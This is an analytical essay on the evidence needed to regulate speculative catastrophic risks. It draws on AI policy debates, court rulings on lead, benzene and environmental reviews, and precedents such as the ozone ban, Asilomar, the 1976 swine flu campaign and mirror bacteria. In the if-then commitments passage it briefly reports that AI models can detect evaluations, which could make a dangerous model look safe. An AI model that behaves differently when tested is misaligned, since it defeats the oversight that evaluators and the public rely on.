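Casper and colleagues' best argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and argue that a government can adopt all of them without first deciding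 which risks are real.

This fits the table above, in which the duty to publish was worthwhile at a much lower probability than the ban. But Casper and colleagues are a little too quick to call the downsides negligible. They may be right that an unnecessary registration requires only some paperwork from a company. An outside risk assessment is more expensive, and a safety report that nobody has the skill to check could reassure people without protecting them. Critics also worry that information gathered this way will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reasonably answer that if it does, the information will have persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

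The two camps have since moved closer. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 article's recommendations were vague and that five of its seventeen writers hadn't disclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. In 2025 all seventeen, with three new colleagues, listed their commercial affiliations and acknowledged that industries had sometimes used the language of evidence to justify inaction. They also asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Most of these requests would fit on the list of 15. The two camps still disagree about whether governments should take stronger measures, such as forbidding a release, before there is enough evidence.

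Transformer suggested handling those measures with if-then commitments, in which a company or government decides in advance what protections must be in place if a model reaches a certain capability. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on building biological weapons, its developer would have to show that a determined person couldn't get such advice from it, and would have to guard the weights against theft. People who disagree about whether the capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

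They would still have to use judgment to predict which capabilities come before the harm. Testers could also miss a capability. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Transformer warned that passing a law could take another 24 months if a legislature starts work only after a model has crossed the threshold.

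### Reasons that citizens can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor question the legitimacy of acting on forecasts of extinction by appealing to a principle of liberal democracy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government would violate this principle if its only reason for a restriction were a forecaster's unexplained 10% estimate of extinction risk. For the same reason, they place the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions rather than on those who give low estimates.

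This seems right about unexplained numbers. A court wouldn't fine a company because an official had a feeling about it.

The asymmetry is harder to defend. A company that builds a dangerous system endangers other people without asking them, and they are owed reasons too. When a government permits the system, it in effect accepts a low estimate of the risk on their behalf, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Liberals have long agreed that the state may stop people from endangering others. Here they disagree about whether anyone is in danger, and a presumption in favour of liberty can't settle that factual question.

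A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments can't publicly justify permitting every activity that someone fears, because there are too many. That is a good reason to require whoever raises an alarm to give their argument first. But once they have made a serious argument, the government owes them an answer, whether or not it decides to act.

The principle also restricts some reasons more than others. Citizens may have no way to check a 10% estimate, but they can follow an account of how a disaster would happen, look for weak steps and read the relevant tests. An official who restricts a technology because of a demonstrated mechanism therefore gives people reasons they can dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept a lower standard when less is at stake. They write that in preparing for economic disruption, it matters less that every reasonable person find the forecast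 justified.

### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the way ethicists argued about nanotechnology and human enhancement. They would begin by saying that *if* some remarkable technology became possible, certain consequences would follow, and would then discuss how society must prepare for those consequences. By the end of the argument, they were treating an improbable possibility as something that demanded attention now. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical concern on imagined futures at the expense of present problems.

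The mistake he describes is easy to make, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds a machine, and a 30% chance that it causes a disaster if built. The chance of disaster from the machine is then 3%. A committee that spends a day discussing what the machine would do may remember the 30% as the chance of disaster, which is ten times too high. The California group's sentence about those who foresee the most extreme risks also begins with an "if", and a reader who remembers only how harmful inaction would be has forgotten that condition.

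But people can reason about a conditional without forgetting the condition. Carlsmith's chain of probabilities does this by giving the "if" its own probability. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that keeping speculative scenarios out of ethical debate would also have drawbacks. If people discuss only what is probable, they will neglect improbable outcomes that matter a great deal, and may notice a technology's dangers only when it is too late to change its design. Nordmann's point about scarce attention is still relevant to a legislature, which can hold only so many hearings in a year. It supports keeping the time spent on remote dangers in proportion to what is at stake, but not ignoring those dangers altogether.

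### Leaded petrol and benzene

In a dispute over leaded petrol, American judges had to decide how much proof a regulator needs before it acts. Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines more efficient. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in stages over five years. Manufacturers of lead additives sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

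Proof that lead emissions harmed people was hard to get. Emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, too short to reveal the effects of a lifetime's exposure. Everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People also took in lead from food and old paint, which made the effect of emissions hard to isolate, and it would have been unethical to expose volunteers to lead in an experiment.

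In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington voted five to four to uphold the Environmental Protection Agency's rule limiting lead in gasoline. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger combines probability and severity, so the agency could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm". This is roughly the same as multiplying the probability of a harm by its size (*p* × *L*). The agency could draw conclusions from trends, theoretical projections and preliminary data that scientists didn't yet regard as fact, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

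Wright relied on a case from the year before about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, from which several towns took their drinking water. The only evidence that swallowing the fibres caused cancer was an acceptable but unproved medical theory. The judges in that case allowed the government to stop the dumping, but gave the company a reasonable time to comply because the risk was fairly remote. They let the strength of the evidence affect the severity of the remedy, much as the idea of inductive risk implies they should.

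The D.C. Circuit also let the agency consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. In Wright's example, air pollution that adds 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood is harmless alone, but becomes a definite threat if food has already added another 30. A regulator who judged each source only by itself could not have restricted any of them.

Even these judges didn't think the severity of a harm could justify regulation however unlikely the harm was. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the trade-off between risk and harm applied only "within reasonable limits". As an example, the majority cited an earlier case in which judges of the same court let the Atomic Energy Commission give the worst class of reactor accident only minimal consideration in an environmental review, because it was so unlikely.

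Congress approved of the lead ruling and in 1977 added similar precautionary language to the Clean Air Act. Part of the ruling's legal basis has since weakened. The majority deferred heavily to the agency's reading of the statute, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges have had to interpret such statutes themselves.

The U.S. Supreme Court demanded more evidence in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, without direct evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at ten parts. Its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless proven otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could meet.

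Five justices voted against OSHA, but they disagreed about why. Four of them, in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that a workplace is unsafe only if it presents a significant risk, and that OSHA had to find such a risk before acting. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk "more likely than not" existed. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance that a glass of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal. The second risk is a million times greater than the first, and agencies were left to decide which risks in between are significant.

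Stevens said this requirement wasn't "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA didn't need scientific certainty or an exact probability, and it could err on the side of protection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. OSHA might have won using its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, this comes to about one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. But OSHA had rejected the estimate instead of arguing that two deaths were too many. In 1987 it imposed the limit of one part per million again, this time with calculations showing a large risk. The requirement for better evidence had delayed the limit by nine years, counting from the original rule.

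The requirement that a significant risk be more likely than not could have odd results when applied to an extreme technological risk. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the bacterium can mutate as the analysts fear. If it can, there is a 20% chance that it destroys the world's cereals, and if it can't, there is no danger. The overall probability of disaster is 2%, which justified a ban in the earlier calculation, yet it is 90% likely that no risk exists. The company's lawyer would say that the regulator had failed the test, and the regulator's lawyer would reply that the 2% is itself the risk, and is 20 times Stevens's figure of one in a thousand. The court in the benzene case didn't have to choose between these readings, because OSHA hadn't tried to show a significant risk under either.

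### Worst cases in environmental reviews

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, American agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued a rule for cases where an agency lacked important information and couldn't get it, because it cost too much or nobody knew how. If the agency still wanted to proceed, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was. In 1983 a federal appeals court in New Orleans applied this rule to a planned port at Galveston, Texas, and required a study of what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo of oil.

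Someone opposing a project therefore only had to show that the agency lacked information about a serious possible harm. Agencies complained that critics could imagine endless disasters, and in 1986 the Council replaced the rule. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if "credible scientific evidence" supported the analysis and it wasn't "pure conjecture".

The federal appeals court for the western states kept demanding worst-case analyses, reasoning that the National Environmental Policy Act itself required them. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State and its effect on a herd of mule deer. The Court unanimously held that the Act had never required a worst-case analysis. It accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's view that the old rule had distorted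 decisions by overemphasising "highly speculative harms".

On March 24, while the justices were preparing this decision, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* points out the irony and notes that the spill overwhelmed efforts to contain it. One accident can't show that the old rule was better, since a worst-case study doesn't by itself provide more boats to respond to a spill. The loss of a tanker's cargo was not pure conjecture, so it would have passed the 1986 test as well.

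The 1986 wording no longer binds agencies either. Congress amended the Act in 2023 to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and in 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations, so each agency now follows the statute and its own procedures. These changes do not forbid an agency to study a worst case, but they make it harder for an outsider to insist on one.

### Hypothetical risks in European courts

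In 1998 the European Union withdrew its authorisation for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, who might then die of untreatable infections. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug presented no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued over the withdrawal.

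In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer, holding that the EU could act before scientists had fully demonstrated how real or how large a danger was, as long as the available data gave it adequate support. Scientists understood how antibiotic resistance could spread, and a Danish experiment had found resistance passing between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The court also held that a preventive measure can't rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. People often quote that line as a victory for sceptics, even though Pfizer lost. The EU could also depart from its committee's advice, but it had to explain why, using evidence of at least equal scientific weight.

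In the EU, a person warning of a danger needs some real data and a plausible mechanism, but not evidence that the harm has already occurred. This standard is close to Henry Shue's test for acting on dangers of unknown probability, but Shue also requires that the conditions for the disaster be building up.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a more extreme warning in 2010. A German citizen had asked it to make the government act against the Large Hadron Collider, which she feared would produce black holes that would destroy the Earth. German constitutional law requires the state to protect life, so citizens can sometimes challenge its failure to act. To that extent, the law already reflects the argument made in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that inaction needs justifying too.

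The court declined to hear the case. The judges said she had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the disaster, and had to deal with the arguments against it. General distrust of the laws of physics wasn't enough. However large the feared loss, she still had to show at least a conceivable connection between the experiments and the end of the world. Otherwise anyone could block any research by predicting a large enough disaster.

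The judges asked only whether the warning addressed the physics, without calculating a probability or deciding who was right about black holes. This is a sensible task for people who aren't physicists, but it favours established science. If the physicists had overlooked something, a citizen without expert allies would have found it very hard to show.

### "Highly unlikely" scenarios

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that set rules for how U.S. federal agencies use research. One rule allows them to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios only where the law requires it or the assumptions and scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the decision. The order cites as an example a climate scenario that agencies had used to assess the effects of warming, in which people burn more coal by the end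 of the century than they could probably mine.

It also cites a lobster-fishing case from 2023. The National Marine Fisheries Service had used pessimistic assumptions about how many endangered whales would die in fishing gear, because it thought it had to give the whales the benefit of the doubt. The D.C. Circuit held that the Service couldn't reason from a worst case, because the Endangered Species Act applies to what is "likely" to harm a species. The same court had upheld the lead rule 47 years earlier, under a statute with the word "endanger". In both cases the judges based the standard of proof on the word Congress had chosen.

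The order is right that officials shouldn't present a remote scenario as a forecast. But it is hard to decide what counts as highly unlikely, since this is usually in dispute for extreme technological risks. Most people would call a 2% chance of losing the world's cereals unlikely, even though it would be intolerable in a cost-benefit analysis. The order's exception for "pertinent" scenarios is broad enough for the official in charge to include such a case if they want to. A senior official appointed by the agency's head handles alleged violations of the order, so a political appointee may make the final decision.

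The White House science office issued guidance on the order in June 2025, and agencies began publishing their plans for carrying it out that August. The order has no expiry date, but any president can revoke it. It doesn't override statutes or give private parties a right to enforce it in court.

### What a person giving a warning must show

| Rule | Who has to make the case | What they must show |
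|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US, 1976 | An agency restricting a product | A significant risk, judged together with its severity; reasoned projections are enough |
| Benzene, US, 1980 | An agency restricting a product | That a significant risk is more likely than not (three justices), without scientific certainty |
| Environmental reviews, US, 1978–86 | A critic of a project | That the agency lacks important information about a serious harm |
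| Environmental reviews, US, from 1986 until the Council withdrew its rules | A critic of a project | Credible scientific evidence for the catastrophe, even if its probability is low |
| Antibiotics, EU, 2002 | An institution banning a product | Adequate support in the available data, without conclusive proof |
| Collider, Germany, 2010 | A citizen who wants the state to intervene | A coherent causal account that answers the opposing arguments |
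| Executive order, US, 2025 | Officials inside an agency | That the law requires an unlikely scenario, or that it is pertinent to the decision |

None of these rules requires anyone to wait for the first deaths, but only the 1978 rule gives much weight to a bare possibility. If the analysts who fear the bacterium could say only that some mutation might let it attack every kind of grass, they would probably lose under all the other rules. If they had a laboratory strain that killed wheat, rice and maize seedlings, they would have a good case under the EU's standard and the lead ruling, though they might still fail to show that a worldwide disaster was more likely than not.

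How much evidence analysts need also depends on whom they are trying to persuade. In the lead and antibiotics cases, the agencies had already decided to act, and the judges asked only whether their reasons were good enough. The German citizen wanted a court to force an unwilling government to act, which courts are much more reluctant to do. So an analyst with moderately good evidence may accomplish more by persuading one regulator than by persuading a hundred members of the public who then go to court.

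An analyst who persuades a legislature needs even less evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may base ordinary economic legislation on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". American judges leave it to voters to punish a legislature that speculates badly. They are stricter when a law restricts speech. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Court said the government must show that the harms such a law addresses are real and "not merely conjectural". A law that required the bacterium's developer to obtain a licence would probably fall under the looser standard. If the law forbade scientists to publish the bacterium's genome, they could argue for the stricter one. A developer forbidden to publish a model's weights might argue for it too, although it is unsettled how far courts would treat weights as speech.

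## What happened when governments acted on severe scenarios?

A court can decide whether a government had enough evidence to act on a warning, but events may never show whether the warning was right. If the government takes a precaution and no disaster follows, it can be impossible to tell whether the precaution worked or the danger never existed.

The more reliable a precaution is, the less anyone can learn from the absence of a disaster about whether the danger was real. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would certainly cause a disaster within ten years if nobody prevented it. Ten years without a disaster would prove that the danger wasn't real if nobody had taken a precaution. But with a precaution that stops a real danger nine times in ten, there is initially a 45% chance that the danger is real and the precaution stops it,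 and a 50% chance that there is no danger. After ten years without a disaster, the regulator should still think it 47% likely that the danger was real (0.45 divided by 0.95).

Other evidence sometimes helps. A neighbouring country may have taken no precaution and come to no harm, or the government may lift the precaution and see what happens.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as propellants in many spray cans, would destroy part of the ozone layer. CFCs react with almost nothing and barely dissolve in water, and roughly all the CFCs ever produced were still in the lower atmosphere. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases must eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine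 atom survives its reactions with ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone. A senior chemist at DuPont, a major producer of CFCs, called the theory that CFCs destroy ozone "utter nonsense", according to BBVA OpenMind's *Whatever Happened to… the Ozone Layer Hole?* (2020). But in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found that the evidence strongly supported the theory. Scientists calculated that if CFC production grew by 10% a year until 1990 and then levelled off, the world would lose 5–7% of its ozone by 1995 and 30–50% by 2050, according to History of Information.

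The United States, Canada and Norway banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978. Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC use in 1974, and manufacturers could switch to cheaper gases such as butane, so the bans cost little. Governments mostly left refrigeration and other uses alone, because substitutes were harder to find.

The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss, if emissions stayed constant, rose to about 16% in 1979 and then fell to 2–4% by 1984. In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by well over 30% since the 1970s. The models had missed this "ozone hole" because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. The critics had been right to distrust the models, but the models had underestimated the danger.

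In September 1987, two dozen countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs, while research flights over Antarctica were still gathering the measurements that would confirm that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Governments later tightened the agreement, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. The EPA estimated that the original agreement would cost the United States roughly $20 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

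CFC levels in the air have been falling since the 1990s, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close around 2066. In 2009 NASA researchers calculated that, if production had kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Nobody can observe that outcome, but scientists have checked the chemistry behind the calculation against the real atmosphere, and the damage slowed after emissions fell. This is unusually good evidence that a precaution worked. The evidence for the 1978 bans is weaker, because growing use of CFCs in other products had cancelled much of their effect by the mid-1980s. Still, the bans were cheap and targeted a well-understood mechanism, and governments could strengthen them once they knew more.

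### Cancer genes in a gut bacterium

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that a bacterium carrying harmful genes could spread cancer. In a letter to *Science* in July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

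According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every researcher observed the moratorium, even though many had protested. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists to report on the debate. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued rules that required stricter containment for experiments suspected to be more dangerous. The riskiest permitted experiments required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and the NIH prohibited a few experiments altogether.

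The main drawback was lost time, and nobody has a good estimate of the total. In 1978, for example, a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to work at a British military laboratory because the rules required the highest level of containment. A rival group avoided the restriction by building the gene from chemicals, and succeeded that summer.

The NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. Experiments had shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was a poor coloniser of the human gut. In another test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, which they fed to mice or injected into them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the rules, and no accident of the kind Berg's group feared is known to have caused an epidemic.

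Laboratories have safely done countless recombinant DNA experiments with only ordinary care, so most of these experiments were almost certainly less dangerous than scientists first feared. Fifty years of safety under the NIH's strictest rules would have proved very little about the danger. The scientists at Asilomar could not have known how the experiments would turn out, and they chose a precaution that was easy to reverse. They could also test the danger on a small scale inside a sealed room, which is uncommon with extreme technological risks.

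### A vaccine for a pandemic that didn't come

In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) recounts that the virus resembled the one scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer then directed the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar ran the vaccination campaign.

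In March Sencer wrote a memo calling a swine flu epidemic a "strong possibility" and proposing to spend $134 million on vaccinating nearly every American. He gave no probability. When the health secretary, David Mathews, later made the case to the White House budget office, he wrote that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". This presented a possibility as a forecast, which Nordmann later complained was happening in debates over nanotechnology.

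President Gerald Ford announced the campaign within two weeks of the memo. Injections began on October 1 and stopped in mid-December, after doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. By then clinics had vaccinated about 45 million people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* reports about 450 cases and cites the CDC's estimate of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Hour Detroit's *The Way It Was* reports about 500 cases and 25 deaths.

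The 1976 warning was one of the few clear false alarms. The pandemic never came, in the United States or anywhere else, and because other countries had not vaccinated their populations, the American campaign can't explain the virus's disappearance.

The decision may still have been reasonable. The $134 million is about $760 million in today's money, or the equivalent of 54 lives at $14.2 million per life. Adding the 25 deaths brings the total to about 80 lives, not counting compensation or the lasting disability of some survivors. If a pandemic would have killed a million Americans and the vaccine would have saved a tenth of them, the campaign could be expected to save more than 80 lives as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about one in 1,250. Sencer and Millar still defended the decision thirty years later.

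The better criticism is that officials decided to make the vaccine and to give it to people at the same time. They could have made it in the spring and stored it until the virus reappeared, as some scientists urged. Sencer thought influenza would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, which was a serious objection. But no other outbreak occurred that summer, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was influenza season. By October a pandemic had become less likely, and officials had no plan for reconsidering their decision in response.

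### Britain prepares for influenza

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the most severe version of an event that they think plausible enough to prepare for. In July 2009, during a pandemic of another swine flu virus, the government published one with 65,000 British deaths. Officials had little to work from except early reports, which made the virus look deadlier than it was because many people with mild cases never saw a doctor. The government lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October.

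An official review later counted 457 deaths and put the cost of the response, including vaccines and antiviral drugs, at about £1.2 billion. Newspapers and many readers had taken the figure of 65,000 deaths as a forecast, though officials hadn't meant it as one. As a forecast, it would have been about 140 times too high. The government deserves some credit for revising the figure so quickly, although it had already committed to buying large amounts of vaccine.

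Planners went on preparing mainly for influenza. In the 2019 national risk assessment, the worst case was about 820,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic, but no more than a few hundred for a newly emerging infectious disease. Covid-19 arrived a few months later and killed more than 230,000 people in the United Kingdom over the next four years.

The total for influenza was several times that for Covid-19, but planners were wrong about the kind of disease, and so about how to respond. In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), its chair, Heather Hallett, criticised them for relying on a single scenario. She also criticised the plans for concentrating on coping with a disease's effects instead of stopping its spread (NHS Providers, 2024). Officials had assumed that a new influenza would spread too fast to contain, so they had stocked antiviral drugs but had no system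 for testing and tracing people on a large scale.

They had some reason to consider other viruses. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024) attributes 132,000 British deaths to the "Russian flu" of 1889–94, which may have been a coronavirus. More recently, the coronaviruses SARS and MERS had killed hundreds of people abroad.

The number also distracted people after Covid-19 arrived. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, formerly the UK's most senior civil servant, said the government acted slowly partly because it focused on how likely the worst case was. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that planners assess a wider range of scenarios.

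Planners can pay full attention to severe outcomes and still fail to plan for the one that happens. More deaths in the influenza scenario would have made no difference, but a second scenario, with a virus that people could contain for a while, might have led officials to prepare for testing. It is impossible to say how many lives that would have saved.

### The climate scenario that many people took for a forecast

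In 2011 climate modellers adopted four hypothetical paths for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed rapid growth in fossil fuel use and no new climate policy. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* explains that RCP8.5's creators intended this path, which would warm the world by nearly 5°C, as a "very high baseline emission scenario" rather than a forecast.

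Researchers found the RCP8.5 scenario useful because strong warming stands out from the natural variation in a model. But many also called it "business as usual", so readers assumed it described the future without new policies. Governments relied on it too. For some years, Britain's most detailed official projections of its local climate were available only for RCP8.5.

No reliable estimate exists of what this cost in total. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, claims in *RCP8.5* that the scenario misinformed many costly rules. Many studies that officials read may well have exaggerated the damage because they used this scenario. But the official American estimate of the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide, which agencies used to justify climate rules, relied on other scenarios.

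In 2022 Luke Kemp, one of the two critics of the "techno-utopian" approach to existential risk, and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C or more, especially how it might combine with famine, war and disease to bring down societies. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already gave too much attention to extreme scenarios, above all RCP8.5. Kemp's group answered that studying a disaster isn't the same as predicting one, and that a catastrophe doesn't require extreme emissions, since the climate might be more sensitive than expected or societies more fragile.

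Both sides seem to have identified a real gap in the research. Hundreds of studies modeled the effect of very high emissions on a crop or a coastline, but far fewer examined how a government might collapse after 3°C of warming.

In April 2026, the scientists designing the next generation of climate scenarios wrote that the high-emissions path had "become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions trends (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump, whose 2025 order on science had used RCP8.5 as its example of an unlikely scenario, declared that the projections had been wrong. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, attributed the change to action on emissions.

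Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* offers a way to divide the credit. It compares RCP8.5 with the average of other scenarios without strong climate policy, and with the new medium scenario:

| Scenario | Approximate warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5°C |
| Average of the other baseline scenarios | 3.5°C |
| New medium scenario | 2.8°C |

If RCP8.5 is treated as the world without action, progress appears to have prevented 1.7°C of warming. With the average baseline, the figure is about 0.7°C, and the extra degree comes from starting with too high a baseline. An exaggerated worst case can thus make a precaution look more successful than it was, though the usual problem is that precautions look less successful than they were. The 0.7°C is also uncertain, since nobody knows which baseline the world would have followed.

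The retreat has continued since April. In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026) reported in July that the highest of the finished scenarios has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. The scientists also dropped the most optimistic path, as Harvey (2026) points out in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*. Lower emissions don't rule out severe warming, because the climate may respond more strongly than the models project.

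### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of them.

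A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment.

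The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They gave up research they had wanted to pursue, which makes their warning better evidence than one from people who had always feared biotechnology. Their reasoning was also more detailed than that for the warning about the grass-killing bacterium, which rested on a bare possibility. Researchers can test parts of it with mirror molecules, for instance by checking how immune cells react to a mirror protein.

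The largest unknown is whether a mirror bacterium could thrive, because it would have trouble digesting many natural nutrients. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that British government advisers thought the reversed molecules might hinder infection as well as help the bacterium avoid the immune system. The scientists who gave the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers could enable the bacterium to digest others.

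The response to mirror cells has been fast for a danger that may be decades away. United Nations University reports that scientists have held conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and that the UN's scientific advisers have distinguished the low risks of mirror molecules from the possibly catastrophic risks of mirror cells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed by stronger government action.

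The United States went further in July 2026, when *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to that category. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban covers only federal money, and according to another footnote, stopping the work nationwide would require further legislation. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their detailed guidance.

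No government had passed a law against making mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the American policy. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. His complaint is about the rules for pathogens in general, which use broad terms that scientists may find hard to apply, while the part about mirror organisms is clearer.

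So far the precaution has probably held back very little research, since the scientists behind the warning don't think anyone is trying to make a mirror bacterium now. Its future effect will depend on which work governments restrict. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as drugs, and a mirror bacterium might one day produce them cheaply. Restrictions on the intermediate steps, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, would affect work already under way. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a dispute in *Nature* over where to set the limits. One participant, the Chinese biochemist Ting Zhu, runs a laboratory that makes mirror-image enzymes and opposes stopping research on mirror molecules.

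Supporters of a ban on mirror organisms don't always give the best reason for it. *More tedium to call out*, by the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, quotes the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall as writing that if an escape would be an existential risk, "even the remotest possibility" must be taken seriously. The same argument would apply to any claimed existential risk, however improbable, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. A much stronger case rests on how immune systems are known to behave and how little would be lost by stopping now. Wain-Hobson complains that the two have defended gain-of-function experiments on ordinary viruses, and asks why their framework permits those but forbids mirror organisms. They could answer that nature already contains defences against ordinary viruses, but that doesn't show that the experiments are safe.

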